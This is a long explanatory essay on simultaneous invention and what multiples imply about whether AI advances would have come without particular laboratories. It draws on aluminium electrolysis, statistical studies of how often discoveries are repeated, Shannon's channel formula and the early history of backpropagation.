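# Simultaneous invention and whether AI progress would have happened anyway

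## The argument from simultaneous invention

Simultaneous invention happens when two or more people, working separately, make the same discovery or invention at about the same time. People have collected cases since at least the early nineteenth century. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite these cases to argue that AI would have advanced at much the same pace without any particular company or research group.

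Aluminium is a standard example of simultaneous invention. Before 1886 the metal cost about as much as silver, because chemists could make it only through a difficult reaction with metallic sodium. According to the American Chemical Society's *Production of Aluminum*, Charles Martin Hall, a recent graduate of Oberlin College in Ohio, spent February 1886 in his family's woodshed trying to make it with electricity. He dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a compound of sodium, aluminium and fluorine, and ran a current through the melt. His first attempts left only a grey deposit, probably silicon from the clay crucible. He then lined the crucible with graphite, and on 23 February he broke open the cooled mass and found small silvery globules of aluminium.

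Paul Héroult, born in the same year as Hall, was working on the same problem in France. According to Beck's *Hall and Héroult and the Discovery of Aluminum Electrolysis*, Hall proceeded step by step with advice from a chemistry professor, while Héroult worked by inspiration in his late father's tannery. Héroult had been dismissed from a Paris mining school after a year, and his dynamo was bought with his mother's last 50,000 francs. He too settled on molten cryolite, and his French patent is dated 23 April 1886. Neither man knew of the other's work. When Hall applied for an American patent in July, he had to prove that he had made the metal before the French patent's date. He did so with evidence from his family and his professor, including two postmarked letters to his brother.

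The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called such cases multiples, meaning discoveries or inventions that two or more people or groups make independently. A singleton has only one known independent discoverer. "Independent" means that each party worked without knowing the other's result or that anyone had achieved it. The counterfactual delay of an advance is how much later it would have come without its actual inventor. If Hall had died in 1885, Héroult would still have had his patent on 23 April, so the counterfactual delay to the aluminium process is at most two months.

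To explain why both men succeeded in the same spring, the American Chemical Society points to conditions they shared. Inventors everywhere knew that cheap aluminium would make a fortune, electrochemistry had matured, and manufacturers were starting to sell large dynamos. The chemistry had been within reach for much longer. The French chemist Henri Sainte-Claire Deville found in 1859 that cryolite dissolves aluminium oxide, according to Distillations' *Aluminum*, a magazine history of the metal, and Hall ran his experiments on the same basic kind of battery that Robert Bunsen had used to electrolyse aluminium compounds in 1854. For 27 years nobody combined these methods successfully, largely because electricity cost too much for the process to be profitable. The coincidence of 1886 therefore marks when the search became worthwhile, long after the invention became possible.

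### The argument in five steps

Applying this reasoning to AI requires a few terms. A neural network is a computer program built from many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, combines the results and passes on a new number. Training sets the weights. A computer repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers. A laboratory, in this debate, is an organisation that designs and trains such networks, whether a company such as OpenAI or a university group. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people.

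The argument then runs as follows.

1. Important discoveries are usually multiples.
2. A multiple shows that a discovery was ready to be made: the necessary knowledge and tools were in place, and several people could use them.
3. The main advances in deep learning were multiples.
4. Each of them would therefore have come soon anyway, without the people who in fact made it.
5. Removing one laboratory would therefore hardly have moved the date of AGI.

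*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay for the AI company Mechanize, begins its list of simultaneous discoveries with Hall and Héroult.

Steps 1 and 3 are claims about the historical record, and the other steps are inferences. Merton, who did more than anyone to promote the study of multiples, accepted step 2 but had reservations about step 4. He wrote that the "inevitability" of a discovery holds only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others tried and failed, so they cannot tell how many searchers it takes to make a solution likely within a given number of years. Merton warned that if the number of searchers falls, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He was criticising the practice of funding only one team per problem to avoid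 duplication. His warning applies equally to a field in which only a few organisations can pay for the largest training runs, since removing one of them removes a good part of the search.

Step 5 has a separate difficulty because it reasons from single advances to a whole sequence. Suppose that a laboratory made five advances, each building on the last, and that rivals matched each one six months later. If the rivals would have reached all five without the laboratory, its absence would have delayed the fifth by six months. If they needed the laboratory's previous result to begin each stage, the delays would add up to two and a half years. The five multiples alone don't show which delay is correct.

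### Overdetermination and backup causes

An outcome is overdetermined when it has enough separate causes that removing any one of them would not have prevented it. For example, if two stones strike a window at the same instant, each hard enough to break it, the window would have broken at that moment even without one of them. An outcome is contingent when it depends on particular people, groups or events, so that without them it could easily have come much later, in another form or not at all.

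The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates a different case, a backup cause, with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him; the second sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire. The dictator would have died either way, but only the first assassin caused his death. A third case, from the philosopher Ned Hall, falls between this one and the two stones. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's passes through the spot where the bottle stood a moment earlier. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would still have broken, slightly later.

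Hall and Héroult resemble Suzy and Billy. Both completed the process, so we know from the record how long the world would have waited for the slower one. A laboratory that would have taken up a problem if its rival had not is more like the second assassin. It might have hesitated or failed, and it would have needed time to get started. Because it produced no dated invention, anyone who relies on it has to estimate what people would have done in circumstances that never arose. Calling both situations "overdetermined" makes the second seem as certain as the first.

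### Three claims of inevitability

"It would have happened anyway" can mean that something would have happened eventually, at about the same time, or in the same form. The philosopher David Lewis drew a similar distinction in his later theory of causation, in which a cause can affect whether, when and how an event occurs.

The easiest claim to defend is that a discovery would have been made eventually, but this settles little because it allows for a delay of a century. Only the claim about when it would have been made bears on step 5. That claim requires either that somebody else was already close or that the yearly discovery rate was high. The rate is the chance that somebody else makes the discovery in a given year if it has not yet been made. If the rate stays at 50 per cent, the average wait is about two years, and if it stays at 5 per cent, the average wait is about twenty.

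Form is the most doubtful of the three. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2009) believes that inventions are inevitable in roughly the period when they appear, but he makes no such claim about their details. Citing a history of Edison's work, he notes that at least 23 people made incandescent lamps before Thomas Edison. By this reasoning, the electric lamp was bound to come, but its filament did not have to be carbonised bamboo.

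Kelly's best case is the four-factor formula, which physicists use to work out whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. Around the time of the Second World War, six teams derived it separately, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union. Spencer Weart compared their versions and found that they differed in notation, in assumptions and in how important each team thought the result was. Four teams treated the formula as mere theory, while two built it into their experiments, and one of those two went on to produce the bomb. Kelly concludes that the particulars of an inevitable invention often matter more to people than its inevitability. In his example, the balance of power would have been different if another team had taken the formula seriously, even though the physics would have been the same.

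### Four tests for a claimed multiple

Lists of simultaneous inventions mix strong cases with weak ones. Four questions help to sort them: were the inventions the same thing, were they independent, how many years apart were they, and which of them did others start to use and build on?

Whether two people made the same invention depends on how loosely one describes it. A description like "a machine that learns from examples" would treat much of the history of AI as the same invention, while one that included every setting would treat no two inventions as the same. A sensible description keeps whatever made the invention useful to the people who came next. By that standard, Hall and Héroult clearly made the same invention, because both ran a current through aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, the step that industry adopted. The case of the astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier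 is less clear. Both predicted where Neptune would be in 1846, but they calculated different orbits that happened to agree at that date.

Independence matters because a thing is much easier to do once someone has shown that it can be done. A group that has seen a rival succeed knows that the effort is worthwhile and can often guess the method. The time it then takes to match the result, called the follower lag, may be far shorter than the counterfactual delay. The gap between two inventors' dates therefore sets an upper limit on that delay only if they worked independently, as with aluminium.

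Two inventors can work independently of each other and still depend on the same third person. Héroult became obsessed with aluminium after reading Deville's 1859 book on the metal, and according to Distillations, the book prompted the research that led to both his and Charles Martin Hall's discoveries. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. Removing one inventor from such a pair would have made little difference, but removing the common source might have prevented both from making the discovery.

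The gap between two inventions has to be measured using the same kind of event for each. Hall probably succeeded in the laboratory first, since he had his globules of aluminium in February and Beck dates Héroult's success to April. But Héroult applied for a patent eleven weeks before Hall if he filed on 23 April, as Distillations reports. The American Chemical Society gives that day as the date the patent was granted. In AI, the event could be the first working experiment, the first public paper or the first released product, and these can be a year or more apart.

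The argument most often goes wrong by neglecting uptake. Many discoveries go unnoticed, and so don't become part of science, until somebody makes them again. An old line of reasoning overlooks this when it holds that all but one of the discoverers in any multiple were superfluous, since the discovery would have been made without them. Merton called that reasoning "logically air-tight and sociologically false". Konrad Zuse, for example, had a working programmable binary computer in Germany in 1941, but engineers in Britain and the United States knew nothing of it, so it had no effect on their work.

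With aluminium, adoption took another two years and a good deal of money. Hall found backers in Pittsburgh in 1888, and by 1893 his improvements had cut the price from $4.86 a pound to 78 cents. According to figures Beck reproduces, Switzerland and France together made 2,032 tonnes in 1900, and the United States made 1,650. This suggests that Héroult's version would have given Europe, at least, an industry without Hall. It is harder to say how soon America would have followed, and the two-month gap between the inventions doesn't help to estimate it.

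### Why publication hides later rediscovery

The historical record is a poor guide to how many people could have made a discovery, because most of them stop trying once somebody has made it. The economist Matt Clancy explains the incentives in *How common is independent discovery?* A patent goes to one inventor, and academic credit goes mostly to whoever is first, so a sensible researcher checks what others have done before starting. The people best able to rediscover a result are also the most likely to hear of it and work on something else instead.

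Researchers who keep working after someone else publishes the same result also tend to be left out of the count of independent discoverers. As Kelly points out, anyone who reaches a result after it is public appears to have confirmed it, however they got there. Other researchers abandon the work before finishing. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard recalled dropping a set of questions when he saw that several authors had begun to follow the same line.

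A singleton can therefore mean that nobody else was close to the discovery, or that several people were close and turned to something else. Merton favoured the second reading. In the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary of his view, singletons were "merely forestalled multiples". This view has some merit, but applying it to every singleton makes the theory impossible to refute. The claim needs support case by case, from notebooks, drafts, patent filings or work done in secret. The wartime physicists provide such evidence, because secrecy kept the six teams from reading one another's results and they all finished the work. If the first team had published, the four-factor formula would probably have been credited to one group.

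## How often discoveries are made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples, which are discoveries or inventions made independently by more than one person. Merton examined 264 in 1961. The psychologist Dean Simonton later collected 1,434 after searching by hand for a decade. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) calls his set the largest so far.

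These lists prove that multiples happen but don't show how often, because nobody who compiled them also counted the discoveries made only once. Simonton's cases run from 1350 to 1990. If people made 3,000 discoveries in that time, nearly half were multiples, but if they made three million, only about one in 2,000 were.

Merton nevertheless concluded that multiples are the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are what need explaining. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who believes that nobody else was close to a discovery. That would be a fair starting point if most discoveries were multiples, but a list of multiples can't establish that without a count of all discoveries.

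### Chance repetition and the long tail

If enough people are searching, some discoveries will be multiples by chance alone. Suppose that many people work on a problem and each has a small, separate chance of solving it. The number who succeed then follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare events. If the average number of solvers per problem is m, the chance that exactly k people solve a given problem is

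m^k × e^(−m) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. With an average of one solver per problem, 37 per cent of problems have no solver, 37 per cent have one, 18 per cent have two, 6 per cent have three and about 1.5 per cent have four.

Simonton examined this model in 1978. In it, multiples are common but discoveries are not inevitable, since more than a third of the problems in the example stay unsolved. The solvers succeed or fail independently, so one person's success is no evidence about whether the others would have succeeded. Without that person, there would have been a 37 per cent chance that nobody solved the problem.

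Real multiples fit the Poisson model badly. Li and colleagues compared it with Merton's cases, Simonton's cases, 880 cases from a database of protein structures and 624 they found through citation records. In all four sets, discoveries with many discoverers were far more common than the model predicts. Li and colleagues accept that this contradicts the model but think it supports Merton's central claim that discoveries are inevitable.

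That conclusion doesn't follow. The simplest explanation of a long tail is that some problems attract many more searchers than others, which leaves more problems unsolved. Suppose that half of all problems have an average of 1.9 solvers and the other half an average of 0.1. The overall average is still one, but 53 per cent of problems have no solver, compared with 37 per cent if every problem had an average of one.

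There is also a question about what the citation records measure. Li and colleagues searched more than 40 million journal articles with a measure called the disruption index. For any paper, let i be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, j the number that cite both it and its references, and k the number that cite only its references. The index is

(i − j) / (i + j + k)

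A paper's disruption index approaches 1 when later authors cite it and stop citing the work it built on. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and an index above 0.2, then looked for papers that shared the same most-cited reference. They treat such papers as multiple discoveries, reasoning that each one replaced the same predecessor. For example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s, using different methods.

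This procedure can't show independence, because it doesn't test whether one author knew of the other's work. James Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's work before he and Francis Crick built their model of DNA, yet Li and colleagues describe Franklin and Gosling as proposing the double helix independently of Watson and Crick in 1953. The procedure also doesn't establish that two papers report the same discovery. As a check, Li and colleagues found that a disruptive paper and its most-cited reference belonged to the same field 62 per cent of the time, against 1.5 per cent expected by chance, but a field as broad as molecular biology contains many separate discoveries.

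*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) found that the index can also miss real multiples. On 11 November 1974 two teams, led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting, announced the discovery of the same particle. Because their papers cited each other and later physicists tended to cite both, the formula treats each paper as old work on which the other depended. The papers scored −0.11 and −0.64, but would have scored 0.085 and 0.80 without the mutual citations.

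Kim and colleagues built a different measure, which pairs papers that later authors use in similar ways. They examined 80 highly cited physics papers that it had paired and judged 64 to be simultaneous discoveries. However, in 30 of the 64, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers. Only 34 involved separate groups, which suggests how far an automatic count can overstate independent discovery.

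### Counting major inventions

The legal scholar Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant new technologies show that two or more teams independently invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. He adds that inventions made by only one team often came from an accident or an experimental error. John Howells and Ron Katznelson disputed his account of the historical cases in a published critique. His argument is also circular if the surveys are lists like Ogburn and Thomas's, whose compilers included only inventions and discoveries made more than once.

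In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter chose the inventions before looking for rivals. He took about 190 inventions dated between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, then looked for anyone else who had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, made a serious attempt, or succeeded or nearly succeeded. He found at least one such rival for 105 inventions (55 per cent), and another success or near-success for 72 (38 per cent). The rate of multiple invention varied little between decades or between types of invention, such as chemical and electrical ones.

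This is the best available estimate for major inventions, far below "almost all". Potter found no rival of any kind for about 85 of the 190 inventions. Some of these may have had rivals who left no trace or who gave up when they heard that someone else had succeeded, so the true share of multiples could be higher.

Potter's definition of a multiple allows long gaps between one person's idea and the next. He counts the transistor because the physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar idea in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs sought to patent its own. Lilienfeld probably never built his device, and it almost certainly wouldn't have worked with the materials of the time. Similarly, Francisco Salvá proposed an electric telegraph in 1804, and Samuel Morse started work on his in 1832, apparently without knowing of Salvá's proposal. Such cases are good evidence that somebody would have had the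 idea eventually, but much weaker evidence that the working invention would have come at about the same time.

Potter found independence the hardest thing to judge. He left out Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber because Hancock apparently began work only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. When historians called two efforts independent, he generally accepted their judgement.

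Contact between inventors can make parallel invention more likely. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, studied engineers who were developing mobile phone standards. They used the standards body's attendance lists for 77 meetings between 1999 and 2010 to see which inventors from rival companies had been in the same room. Meeting in person made similar inventions up to about five times as likely. Reading the same meeting documents had a smaller effect. Two companies that patent similar ideas in the same year may therefore have drawn on the same conversation.

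### Counting from a whole population

Other researchers have started from all the work in a field, important or not, and counted the repeats. Their rates are much lower.

The earliest of these studies is Warren Hagstrom's survey from the spring of 1966. He asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anybody had ever "anticipated" them, meaning published their result first. According to Clancy, 63 per cent said this had happened at least once in their careers, and 16 per cent more than once. Clancy bases a rate per project on the 1.2 per cent who said somebody had already anticipated their current research. If scientists are on average halfway through a project when they answer a survey, rivals anticipate about 2.5 per cent of projects before completion.

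*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Journals require these scientists to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps the structure hidden, usually for two to six months, until about the time the paper appears. If two teams deposit the same structure before either is released, neither can have copied it from the other's entry.

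Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in the archive, or 5 per cent. Only some of the teams in a race lose, so a project's chance of losing a race between submission and publication was about 3 per cent. Clancy, who used an earlier version of the study, reports that 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

This is probably the cleanest evidence of independence in any of these studies, but it misses rivals who were further behind, such as a team that would have made the same discovery two years later. Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average estimated the chance of losing a race at this stage at 27 per cent, nine times the measured figure. Scientists' recollections that a rival was about to beat them therefore deserve some caution.

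Two further studies tried to identify repeated ideas from the text and citations of papers. Painter and colleagues studied evolutionary medicine, a field that borrows many of its concepts from other parts of science. Between 2007 and 2011, researchers in the field introduced 3,488 new technical words that appeared again in a later year. For 197 of these words, or 5.6 per cent, more than one paper introduced the word in the same year. Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is a more plausible rate of independent discovery, because some of these papers had the same author.

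Michaël Bikard looked for "paper twins", pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. That is fewer than four pairs per 10,000 papers, but most papers could not have qualified, because each twin needed at least five citations and at least three papers citing both had to be available in full. If only one paper in 50 met these conditions, there would be about two pairs per 100 eligible papers. The method also depends on scientists sharing credit. Bikard told INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that journals sometimes print very similar articles next to each other to share credit, whereas the institutions that govern technological inventions don't share it in this way.

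Patents give the lowest rate. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide who had been first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period and gets a rate of about 0.02 per cent. But an interference could arise only if the rival inventor also applied for a patent, so the figure leaves out everyone who gave up before applying.

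Rejected applications give a higher figure. Cotropia and Schwartz followed 1.4 million American patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Over the next decade, patent examiners cited about 14 per cent of them as grounds for rejecting a later application as not new. Many of those applicants could narrow their claims and try again. Clancy estimates that at most 57 per cent of such rejections were serious enough to end the application, so at most about 8 per cent of patents were reinvented in a decade, or 0.8 per cent a year. He puts little weight on this number. Some of the later applicants had probably copied the earlier patent, while other people who could have reinvented it searched the records and stopped.

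### Why the lists and the counts disagree

Potter's 38 per cent and the 2 to 3 per cent from population studies can both be right, because they cover different sets of discoveries. Most papers and patents have little influence, and few people would compete to produce them. An idea that promises fame or money attracts more searchers, so it is more likely to be a multiple, and it is also more likely to appear on a list of historic inventions.

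The protein data support this explanation. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each structure would bring, using only what scientists could have known before starting work. Structures with higher expected citations attracted more teams, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. In Hagstrom's survey, too, scientists with more citations were more likely to say that somebody had anticipated them.

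The protein study counts only discoveries made within months of each other, while Potter accepts rivals who were decades apart. This difference accounts for part of the gap between their results.

Clancy concludes that science has much redundancy in its most important ideas and little in its details. He worries about the exceptions, which are ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people look for these, so if one searcher gives up, the next may take a very long time to appear. Potter is less worried, because the overall rate of multiples on his list is high even though it includes inventions, such as electrical induction, that people recognised as important only later. He admits this is weak evidence, because he didn't calculate separate rates for inventions that looked important in advance and those that didn't.

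The later fame of an AI advance is a poor guide to how many people were looking for it. A better guide is how many researchers thought the idea worth pursuing before anyone had shown that it worked.

### Science divided by war

War has occasionally cut scientists off from one another for years, which comes closer to an experiment on whether discoveries are inevitable. If they are, scientists on both sides should keep making the same ones.

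During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists from the two sides largely stopped meeting at conferences. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the share of citations going to enemy papers fell by 85 per cent. They also translated paper titles into English and measured statistically how similar their topics were, comparing each paper with the five most similar titles from its own side and the five most similar from the enemy's. Before 1914, an American paper was about as similar to papers from Germany and its allies as to other American papers. The similarity to enemy papers then declined every year until the end of the war.

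This suggests that scientists choose their topics partly by reading one another, and that their topics diverge when they lose contact. It doesn't show that either side missed an important discovery, because titles reveal only what people were working on and not what they found. The war may also have pushed scientists on each side towards different problems. But six teams derived the four-factor formula behind wartime secrecy, which is evidence that scientists can reach the same result without contact.

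The Cold War separation lasted longer. Borjas and Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of mathematics in Moscow from the 1930s, and how his student Vladimir Arnold opened up a new area of geometry. American mathematicians did much less in these fields than the size of their community would suggest. When contact resumed around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had already worked extensively on such problems.

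Important discoveries were also made independently in the West and the Soviet Union. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) lists Cook's theorem among its examples. Stephen Cook proved the theorem in Toronto in 1971, and Leonid Levin proved it independently in the Soviet Union. It founded the modern study of which problems are hard for computers.

Clancy points out that if the rate of independent discovery were 2 or 3 per cent, and Soviet and American mathematics had been completely separate, Americans should have been unaware of most Soviet results. The arrival of Soviet mathematics after 1990 should then have transformed the subject. But Borjas and Doran found little change in the total number of papers or citations. Perhaps the most important results had reached Americans anyway, or Americans had found their own versions. Clancy suggests testing this directly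 by taking the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and counting how many had an American counterpart.

### Shannon and other proposed singletons

People who doubt that discoveries are inevitable often cite Claude Shannon's information theory, which he published in 1948. The information theorist Robert McEliece wrote that the time was ripe for Einstein's special relativity but not for Shannon's work, whose significance even communication specialists struggled to grasp.

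The best-known result of the theory is a formula for the greatest rate at which a channel, such as a telephone line, can carry information reliably:

C = W × log₂(1 + P/N)

Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel is C = W log₂(1 + P/N), where C is the rate in bits per second, W is the range of frequencies the channel can carry, P is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. *On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule* (Rioul and Magossi, 2014) shows that seven people besides Shannon arrived at similar formulas at about the same time.

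Most of them used a simple argument. If a signal has strength S and the receiver can't detect changes smaller than the noise n, it can tell about 1 + S/n levels apart. Each measurement therefore carries log₂(1 + S/n) bits. William Tuller, one of the seven, had just completed the basic work for his version when he learned in the spring of 1946 that Shannon was working on the subject. He learned the details only in the summer of 1948, about eight months after finishing his own work. The French engineer Jacques Laplume published the same kind of result in April 1948.

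The seven did not all work independently. Stanford Goldman first heard of the formula from Tuller. Shannon and André Clavier spoke at the same meeting in New York in November 1947, which C. W. Earp mentioned in his own article. *Laplume, sous le masque*, by Flandrin and Rioul, cites a report in the magazine *Electronics* that Tuller and Herbert Sullivan were there too. Rioul told I'MTech, in *Claude Shannon, a legacy transcending digital technology* (2016), that all of these researchers except Laplume moved in the same circles. Because Laplume was outside those circles, the formula still counts as a multiple discovery even if the others influenced one another.

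None of the seven had the rest of Shannon's theory. Shannon proved that at any rate below C, a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes. The mathematician Norbert Wiener came closest, with a derivation that also used probability and a logarithmic measure of information, but he didn't apply it to a precise problem of communication. Engineers knew from Shannon's theorem that much better codes must exist, but it didn't show them how to build one. They first came near his limit in 1991, with a method called turbo coding.

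In information theory, engineers would have had the formula in 1948 even without Shannon, but nobody has identified a second discoverer of the coding theorem. McEliece's remark suggests that few people were close to finding it. Shannon's publication ended the search, so we can't tell from the record how long the next person would have taken.

A singleton, or discovery made only once, is easier to confirm when it goes unnoticed, because other people can still make it independently. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but few scientists noticed, and three botanists reported similar results in 1900. The 34-year gap suggests that the chance of rediscovery in any given year was very low for most of that time. However, biologists started to build on the laws only in 1900, so genetics might have developed in much the same way without Mendel.

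General relativity looks like a multiple discovery but probably wasn't one. The mathematician David Hilbert submitted a paper on the theory's equations in November 1915, five days before Einstein submitted his final version. But Hilbert had taken up the problem after Einstein lectured on it in Göttingen that summer. Without Einstein, Hilbert probably would not have been working on it, so the five-day gap is no guide to how long the theory would have been delayed.

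### From a yearly rate to a delay

The rates in these studies can be turned into rough estimates of delay. Let h be the yearly discovery rate. The chance that nobody makes the discovery in a given year is 1 − h. If the rate stays the same, the chance that nobody makes it in T years is

(1 − h)^T

and the average wait is about 1/h years.

| Yearly discovery rate | Chance that nobody has found it after 5 years | Chance that nobody has found it after 20 years | Average wait |
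|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 96% | 85% | 125 years |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 50 years |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 33 years |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 10 years |
| 30% | 17% | less than 0.1% | 3 years |

Clancy puts the chance that someone else will publish the idea behind an ordinary paper at 2 to 3 per cent a year, assuming a project lasts a year. At that rate, if somebody abandons an idea, probably nobody else will publish it in the next 20 years. If projects last two years, the chance that nobody does rises to between 74 and 82 per cent. For important ideas he suggests 10 per cent a year, as an illustration rather than a measurement. At that rate, the chance that nobody publishes the idea in 20 years falls to 12 per cent.

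The protein data suggest that Clancy's rate for ordinary work may be too low, at least in that field. Hill and Stein's 3 per cent covers only the two to six months between deposit and release. If the risk were constant, it would be between 6 and 17 per cent a year. The risk may vary, though, because rivals tend to finish at similar times when a new technique or sample becomes available to all of them.

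In a study excerpted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, Potter asked Claude, an AI model, to estimate when each of 166 inventions first became straightforward to make. For more than half of them, the estimate was within ten years of the actual date of invention. If the chance of an invention being made were the same every year after it became straightforward, a median wait of ten years would correspond to a chance of about 7 per cent a year. That figure includes the chance that the actual inventor would make it, so the chance of someone else doing so would have been lower. The estimates are also an AI model's judgements, made with hindsight about which obstacles mattered.

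These calculations assume a constant rate, which is least realistic in a fast-moving field. Suppose the rate starts at 2 per cent and doubles every year as computers get cheaper and more people join. The chance that nobody makes the discovery in five years is then 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84 × 0.68, or 49 per cent. At a constant 2 per cent, it would take 34 years to reach even odds of a discovery. A rate can also fall, for example when researchers decide that an approach has failed and move on.

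### What one gap can show

The gap between two independent inventors sometimes settles how much later an advance would have come without the first inventor. But it is much less informative about the underlying rate of discovery, which is needed to judge how long a similar advance would take or what would have happened if both inventors had been absent.

If two inventors made the same discovery six months apart, that single gap fits any average wait between discoveries from two months to nearly ten years, at 90 per cent confidence. This assumes that discoveries arrive at random at a constant rate, so that the waiting time follows an exponential distribution. If the average wait is M years, the chance of a gap of g years or less is then 1 − e^(−g/M). With an average wait of two months, only 5 per cent of gaps would be six months or longer, and with an average wait of 9.7 years, only 5 per cent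 would be six months or shorter.

More cases narrow the range considerably. With six independent gaps averaging six months, it would run from about three to fourteen months, provided that the same rate applied to all six and nobody had chosen them because they were short.

That last condition is hard to meet, since people notice simultaneous inventions because they are close together. Suppose a historian records a second inventor only if they arrived within two years of the first. If the true average wait is three years, the recorded gaps will average about 11 months. If it is ten years, they will average just under 12 months. The two lists would look almost the same, although in the second case more than 80 per cent of the discoveries had no second inventor within two years and so were left off.

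## Backpropagation, invented several times between 1960 and 1986

Neural networks learn mainly by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributes to a network's error. Researchers in control engineering, numerical analysis and other fields worked out the same calculation from about 1960 onwards, but it became a standard way to train neural networks only after 1986. The delay makes it possible to compare the method's invention with its adoption.

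### How the calculation works

For example, a network might have one input, one output and one hidden unit between them. If the input is 2 and the first weight, w₁, is 0.5, the hidden unit receives their product, 1. It passes this through a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to get 0.731. The second weight, w₂ = 2, multiplies that to give an output of 1.462. If the correct answer is 1, the output is 0.462 too high. A common measure of error is half the square of this difference, here 0.107.

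To reduce the error, we need its derivative with respect to each weight, which is how fast the error changes as that weight changes. The chain rule of calculus gives the derivative by multiplying the rates of change at every step between the weight and the error. Backpropagation starts at the error and works back through the network:

- The error changes 0.462 times as fast as the output.
- The output changes 0.731 times as fast as w₂, so the derivative for w₂ is 0.462 × 0.731, or about 0.34.
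- The output changes twice as fast as the hidden unit's value, so the error changes 0.462 × 2 = 0.924 times as fast as that value.
- The slope of the sigmoid at this point is 0.731 × (1 − 0.731) = 0.197, and the hidden unit's input changes twice as fast as w₁. The derivative for w₁ is therefore 0.924 × 0.197 × 2, or about 0.36.

Both derivatives are positive, so both weights should fall. Subtracting a tenth of each derivative gives w₁ = 0.464 and w₂ = 1.966, and the error drops from 0.107 to 0.084. Repeating this step is called gradient descent.

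The backward order saves work because each layer reuses the results from the layer after it. The obvious alternative, nudging one weight at a time and rerunning the whole network, takes n + 1 runs for n weights. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) quotes the mathematician Phil Wolfe's observation that a careful calculation of all the derivatives usually takes about 1.5 times as much computation as one run, however many weights there are.

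The smooth curve matters as much as the order. Most early neural networks used units whose output jumped from 0 to 1 when their input passed a threshold. The slope of such a unit is zero everywhere except at the jump. Replacing 0.197 with zero in the example makes the derivative for w₁ zero, so the calculation no longer shows which way to move that weight.

### The inventors and what each had

Control engineers invented the method first, while working on problems such as how best to steer a vehicle to its destination. A change in steering affects every later moment of the journey, so Henry Kelley in 1960 and Arthur Bryson in 1961 worked backwards from the end to find the effect of each change. *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure* (Dreyfus, 1990) showed that training a neural network is a standard problem of this kind. The network's layers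 correspond to the moments of the journey, and its weights to the steering.

Seppo Linnainmaa, a master's student in Helsinki, wanted to know how rounding errors build up in a long computer calculation. According to Griewank, he was in a Copenhagen park in 1970 when he thought of treating the calculation as a graph of small steps and going through it backwards to find how an error at each step would affect the result. Programmers now call this the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, and *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a survey of the subject, treats backpropagation as essentially the same thing. Linnainmaa wrote his thesis in Finnish, and some of it appeared in English only in 1976. He did not promote the method as an efficient way to calculate derivatives. Others found it while modelling chemical processes, designing circuits and writing compilers. Griewank found it again in 1987,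 when a colleague challenged him to name a function whose derivatives could not be calculated so efficiently.

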